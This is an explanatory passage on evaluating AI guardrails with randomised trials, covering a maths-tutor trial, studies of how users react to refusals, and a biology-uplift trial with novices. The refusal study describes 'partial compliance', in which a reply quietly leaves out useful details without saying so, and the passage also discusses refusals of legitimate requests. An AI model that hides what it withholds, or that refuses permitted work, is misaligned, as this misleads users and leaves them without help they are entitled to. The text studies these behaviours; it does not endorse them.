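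Random assignment should apply to accounts, not to single prompts. Otherwise a user could get past a block by trying again, and the company couldn't measure how one block affects the rest of a conversation.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose the threshold design partly because randomly withholding content moderation is hard to justify. Leaving some users unmoderated can expose others to harmful content, and malicious users could exploit the lack of moderation.

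Whether withholding the filter is acceptable depends partly on the expected number of harmful answers. If 1% of accounts send a million prompts and the filter flags 0.05% of them, it will flag 500. With the shares from the shadow-mode example, 60 of those would get harmful answers. A bank that uses a filter to stop its chatbot from giving tax advice could accept 60 such answers and correct them afterwards, but even one may be too many if the filter blocks help with biological weapons.

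Withholding is therefore best suited to guardrails against minor or reversible harms. The company should keep the model's own safety training and all other filters active, exclude children and people in crisis, and stop the test after a preset number of serious incidents. It also needs a reliable way to recognise the users it means to exclude. OpenAI asked for feedback during a simulated psychosis on an account in its teen mode, which suggests that such exclusions can fail.

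When a guardrail is new, the company can randomise the order in which accounts receive it. Accounts that receive it a few weeks later serve as the comparison group, and nobody loses a protection they already had. ChatGPT for Teens reached accounts gradually, so OpenAI could have randomised the order and recorded each account's start date. It would still have had to justify any delay for teenagers at serious risk. Perhaps it could have avoided that delay by giving them the alerts immediately and randomising only lower-risk features such as homework reminders.

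## Randomised trials of guardrails with people

Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens counted the replies that named a crisis hotline. The testers were posing as teenagers, so the counts can't show whether naming a hotline leads more people to call one. However good the judge, scoring outputs doesn't measure what users do afterwards. They may ignore sound advice, or use a search engine to find an answer the model refused to give.

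To find out whether a guardrail helps people, a tester can randomly assign some to a guarded system and others to an unguarded one, then compare what happens to them:

effect on people = average outcome with the guarded system − average outcome with the unguarded system

A trial of reminders to take a break could measure how long people used the chatbot over the following week, not whether the reminder appeared. Withholding help from people in crisis could be dangerous, so a trial of crisis messages could instead compare two wordings and measure which leads more people to seek support.

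People usually can't go through both conditions, as prompts can, because a student who has learned a topic with one tutor can't unlearn it before using the other. The trial therefore compares different people, whose differences add noise. Researchers may also have to assign whole classrooms to each condition, since classmates influence each other. The number of classrooms then limits precision more than the number of students does, just as the number of requests matters more than the number of paraphrases of each request.

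### A mathematics tutor with guardrails

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two tutors with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). PNAS published the paper in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, has the same main results and describes the trial in detail.

In autumn 2023, about 50 classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute sessions. In each one, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The practice and exam scores both counted towards the students' grades, and independent graders marked the work.

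The researchers assigned each class to one of three arms, which differed only during practice:

- The control arm had the textbook and course notes.
- GPT Base was a chat window like ChatGPT's, running on GPT-4. Its prompt contained the problem and told the model to help the student solve it.
- GPT Tutor used the same model and chat window with a much longer prompt.

GPT Tutor's guardrails were all instructions in its prompt. They told the model to ask for the student's work before helping, to reveal as little as possible at first, and never to give the full solution. The prompt also contained the correct solution, common mistakes and advice on responding to them, all written by teachers.

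| Arm | Practice score | 95% interval | Exam score | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Control | 28.4% | – | 32.1% | – |
| GPT Base, compared with control | +13.7 points | +7.6 to +19.8 | −5.4 points | −9.7 to −1.1 |
| GPT Tutor, compared with control | +36.1 points | +29.8 to +42.4 | −0.4 points | −2.9 to +2.1 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% relative to the control arm, and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. On practice scores alone, both tutors appeared to help. Once students lost access, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control arm, and those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same. The trial therefore gives no evidence that GPT Tutor taught students more than a textbook would have.

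The effect of the guardrails is the difference between the two tutors: 22.4 points in practice and 5.0 points in the exam. The main results compare each tutor with the control arm and give no standard error for this difference. If the two exam estimates were independent, the 95% interval for the exam difference would run from about 0 to 10 points, but it is probably somewhat narrower because both estimates use the same control arm. The guardrails therefore probably prevented most of the harm, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

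In five class sessions, students didn't use the assigned tool, in some cases because laptops arrived late. The researchers still counted those students in their original arms (an intention-to-treat analysis), which keeps the groups comparable. Leaving these sessions out gave similar results.

The students misjudged their own learning, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the harm. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

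### Which part of the tutor helped

The trial measured the effect of GPT Tutor's whole prompt, but not of any one instruction in it, because Bastani and colleagues made two large changes at once. They gave the model the solutions and told it not to reveal them.

Either change could have affected the results. When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT Base for the answers to the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Supplying the solutions might therefore have raised practice scores even if the tutor had still given answers away. The ban on giving students full solutions might also have protected learning even if the tutor had not been supplied with the solutions.

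Bastani and colleagues argue that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" and that this caused most of the harm. Students most often asked it for the answer. Its logical errors lowered their practice scores but had no significant effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. If students had studied the faulty solutions, the errors should have carried over to the exam.

The estimates behind this argument are too imprecise to settle it. In the same analysis, students lost an estimated 3.5 points (standard error 2.7) on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base always got right. The estimated loss is about 5.5 points at GPT Base's average error rates, so errors account for more than a third of it. None of these components is statistically significant by the usual standard.

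A full factorial trial, with four versions of the tutor, could separate the effects of the two changes. Their relative effects have probably changed since 2023. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so supplying the solutions would add less, and students who copied their answers would get better practice scores without learning more.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) studied more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County. It randomised AI support separately from a rule that made progress depend on mastering the material, and tested the students a week later. Students with AI support moved more slowly and attempted fewer questions.

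### Later trials of AI and learning

The SSRN record for the paper by Bastani and colleagues, last revised in April 2026, lists no correction. Later trials used different tools, subjects and students, so they test the general conclusion without repeating the experiment.

*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) assigned 334 university students to a textbook alone, a textbook with unrestricted access to an AI tutor, or a tutor they could use only after reading independently. Access to a tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did significantly better than those with restricted access. The restriction controlled when students could use the tutor, whereas GPT Tutor's instructions controlled what it told them. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that every limit on an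 AI tutor protects learning.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic with or without AI. Access to AI raised test scores by 0.25 standard deviations, and the gain was still there a week later. According to the July revision, students with access used off-the-shelf AI to learn and to write an essay, then took the tests without it.

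In these two trials, ordinary AI access improved learning, so there was no average harm for a guardrail to repair. The task may explain this. A student can copy the answer to a mathematics problem without understanding it, but may have to read and select material to write an essay. The students' ages could also matter. None of the trials varied either feature alone, so both explanations remain guesses.

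A trial at the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2025) was closer to the Turkish design. Thirty-three students worked on a computing problem with a guarded tutor called Iris, with ChatGPT or without AI, and the three groups performed similarly. With about 11 students per group, however, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. The effects in the other trials were far smaller than that, so this result provides almost no evidence about whether the guardrails helped.

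Alp Sungu, one of the researchers on the Turkish trial, said they had tested one tool with "fairly simple prompt engineering" (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). The trial also covered one subject at one school, when chatbots were new, and measured learning only at the end of each session.

### How people react to refusals

A guardrail can also change how people feel about a system, which is easier to measure than what they learn. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people in the United States each rated replies to eight requests, for a total of 3,840 ratings. The requests, such as a question about how vaccines work, looked neutral. For half of the requests, the researchers gave participants a harmless motive, such as research for a medical assignment. For the rest, they gave a malicious one, such as writing a speech that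 falsely calls vaccines harmful.

GPT-4o had written the replies in advance. Some answered the request in full, and the others refused in one of four ways: a flat refusal with no reason, a refusal with a reason, a redirection to related information, or what the researchers called partial compliance, a vague, general answer that leaves out the useful details without saying so.

Participants rated each reply from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings of full answers and the change in points for each kind of refusal:

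| Reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full answer | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.35 | 5.96 | 2.30 |
| Flat refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.63 | −2.36 | +2.85 |
| Explained refusal | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.10 | −1.45 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.77 | −1.71 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.94 | −0.62 | +1.11 |

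These are large effects on a seven-point scale. Partial compliance reduced satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The form of the reply explained 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, while the motive explained 0.04%.

Zheng and colleagues put even more weight on whether a reply matched people's expectations, which explained 73% of the variation in satisfaction. But participants rated both after reading the reply, so the figure shows that the two ratings are correlated, not that meeting expectations causes satisfaction.

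The researchers also report that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with harmless motives, but their own figures contradict this. The regression includes a variable for whether the reply suited the motive. Because the motive and the form of the reply already determine that variable, the individual coefficients have no unique values, though their sums for a particular motive and reply are still meaningful. Based on these sums, people with malicious motives were about 0.7 points more satisfied with a flat refusal than people with harmless motives, and about equally satisfied with partial compliance.

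#### Perception and safety

None of these ratings measures safety. By the same calculation, participants with malicious motives were only 0.3 points less satisfied with full answers than those with harmless motives were, so a developer who chose guardrails by user approval alone would choose to have none.

The study also couldn't test whether any form of refusal prevents harm, because the researchers had checked that no reply contained harmful content. A vague answer to a dangerous request might still reveal something useful, and an expert would have to judge that separately.

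Participants' perceptions of transparency can be misleading. Of the four refusals, they rated partial compliance the most transparent, although it is the only one designed to hide that it is withholding something. A patient who gets a vague answer to a legitimate question may act on incomplete advice instead of asking someone else, as they would know to do after a flat refusal.

User reactions matter for safety if frustrated people move to a system with weaker protection. Zheng and colleagues asked participants whether they would keep using the chatbot but didn't observe whether they did. The participants were also playing roles, and the researchers couldn't confirm that they stayed in them. Someone who really needs the information might react differently.

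### Trials of guardrails against misuse

A guardrail against misuse is supposed to stop people from doing something harmful that the model would have helped them do. Testing that requires three arms, all with access to the internet. Let N be the share of people who succeed at the task without a model, U the share with an unguarded model, and G the share with a guarded one. Then

help from the unguarded model = U − N

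guardrail's effect = U − G

help that remains = G − N

Suppose 5% of participants succeed without a model, 15% with an unguarded model and 7% with a guarded one. The unguarded model adds 10 percentage points, and the guardrail removes 8 of them, leaving 2. A trial with only the guarded and unguarded arms would measure the 8-point reduction, but it wouldn't show whether the 7% who succeeded with the guarded model did so because of it or would have succeeded with a search engine.

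Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran two of these arms in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which arm each result came from.

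Safety classifiers were off for all the models, so the trial had no arm with guardrails. The models may still have refused some requests because of their training.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models greatly raising the completion rate, leaving it unchanged or lowering it.

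Adding a third arm of 77 people with guarded models could not have shown a significant benefit from the guardrail. Even if none of them had succeeded, comparing that result with the 4 successes in the existing model arm would have given a two-sided p-value of about 0.12. People with guarded models would also still have had the internet, which was enough for 5 of the 76 people in the control arm to succeed. Reporting that "only 5% of people succeeded with the guarded model" would credit the guardrail for failures caused by the difficulty of the tasks.

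The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but far fewer people finished. They calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models did better in four of the five tasks and reached 21 of 22 intermediate steps more often. A combined analysis of these steps suggests that the models probably helped them progress.

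A guardrail trial could therefore also measure intermediate steps. The clearest candidate is growing cells, which 68.8% of people managed with models and 55.3% managed without them, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. If the true rates matched these, a trial would need about 200 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a guardrail that removed all of the models' help, and about 800 per arm for one that removed half.

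Growing cells is also a routine skill that biology students need to learn, so a guardrail that blocked all help with it would mostly refuse legitimate requests. The trial would need to measure the guardrail's effect on harmless work as well as on misuse.

Ethical trials have to use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, but a well-designed filter should allow requests about harmless tasks. The guarded and unguarded models might then give identical help, and the trial would show no effect even if the filter blocked every dangerous request. Researchers could adjust the filter to block the stand-in, but they would then be testing a modified guardrail and would have to show separately that the original catches dangerous requests equally well.

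The results also come from models available in mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating these results as a worst-case estimate of risk, because both the models and people's skill in using them are improving. If a newer model helped novices much more, a guardrail could prevent more harm, and a trial of the same size might detect its effect.
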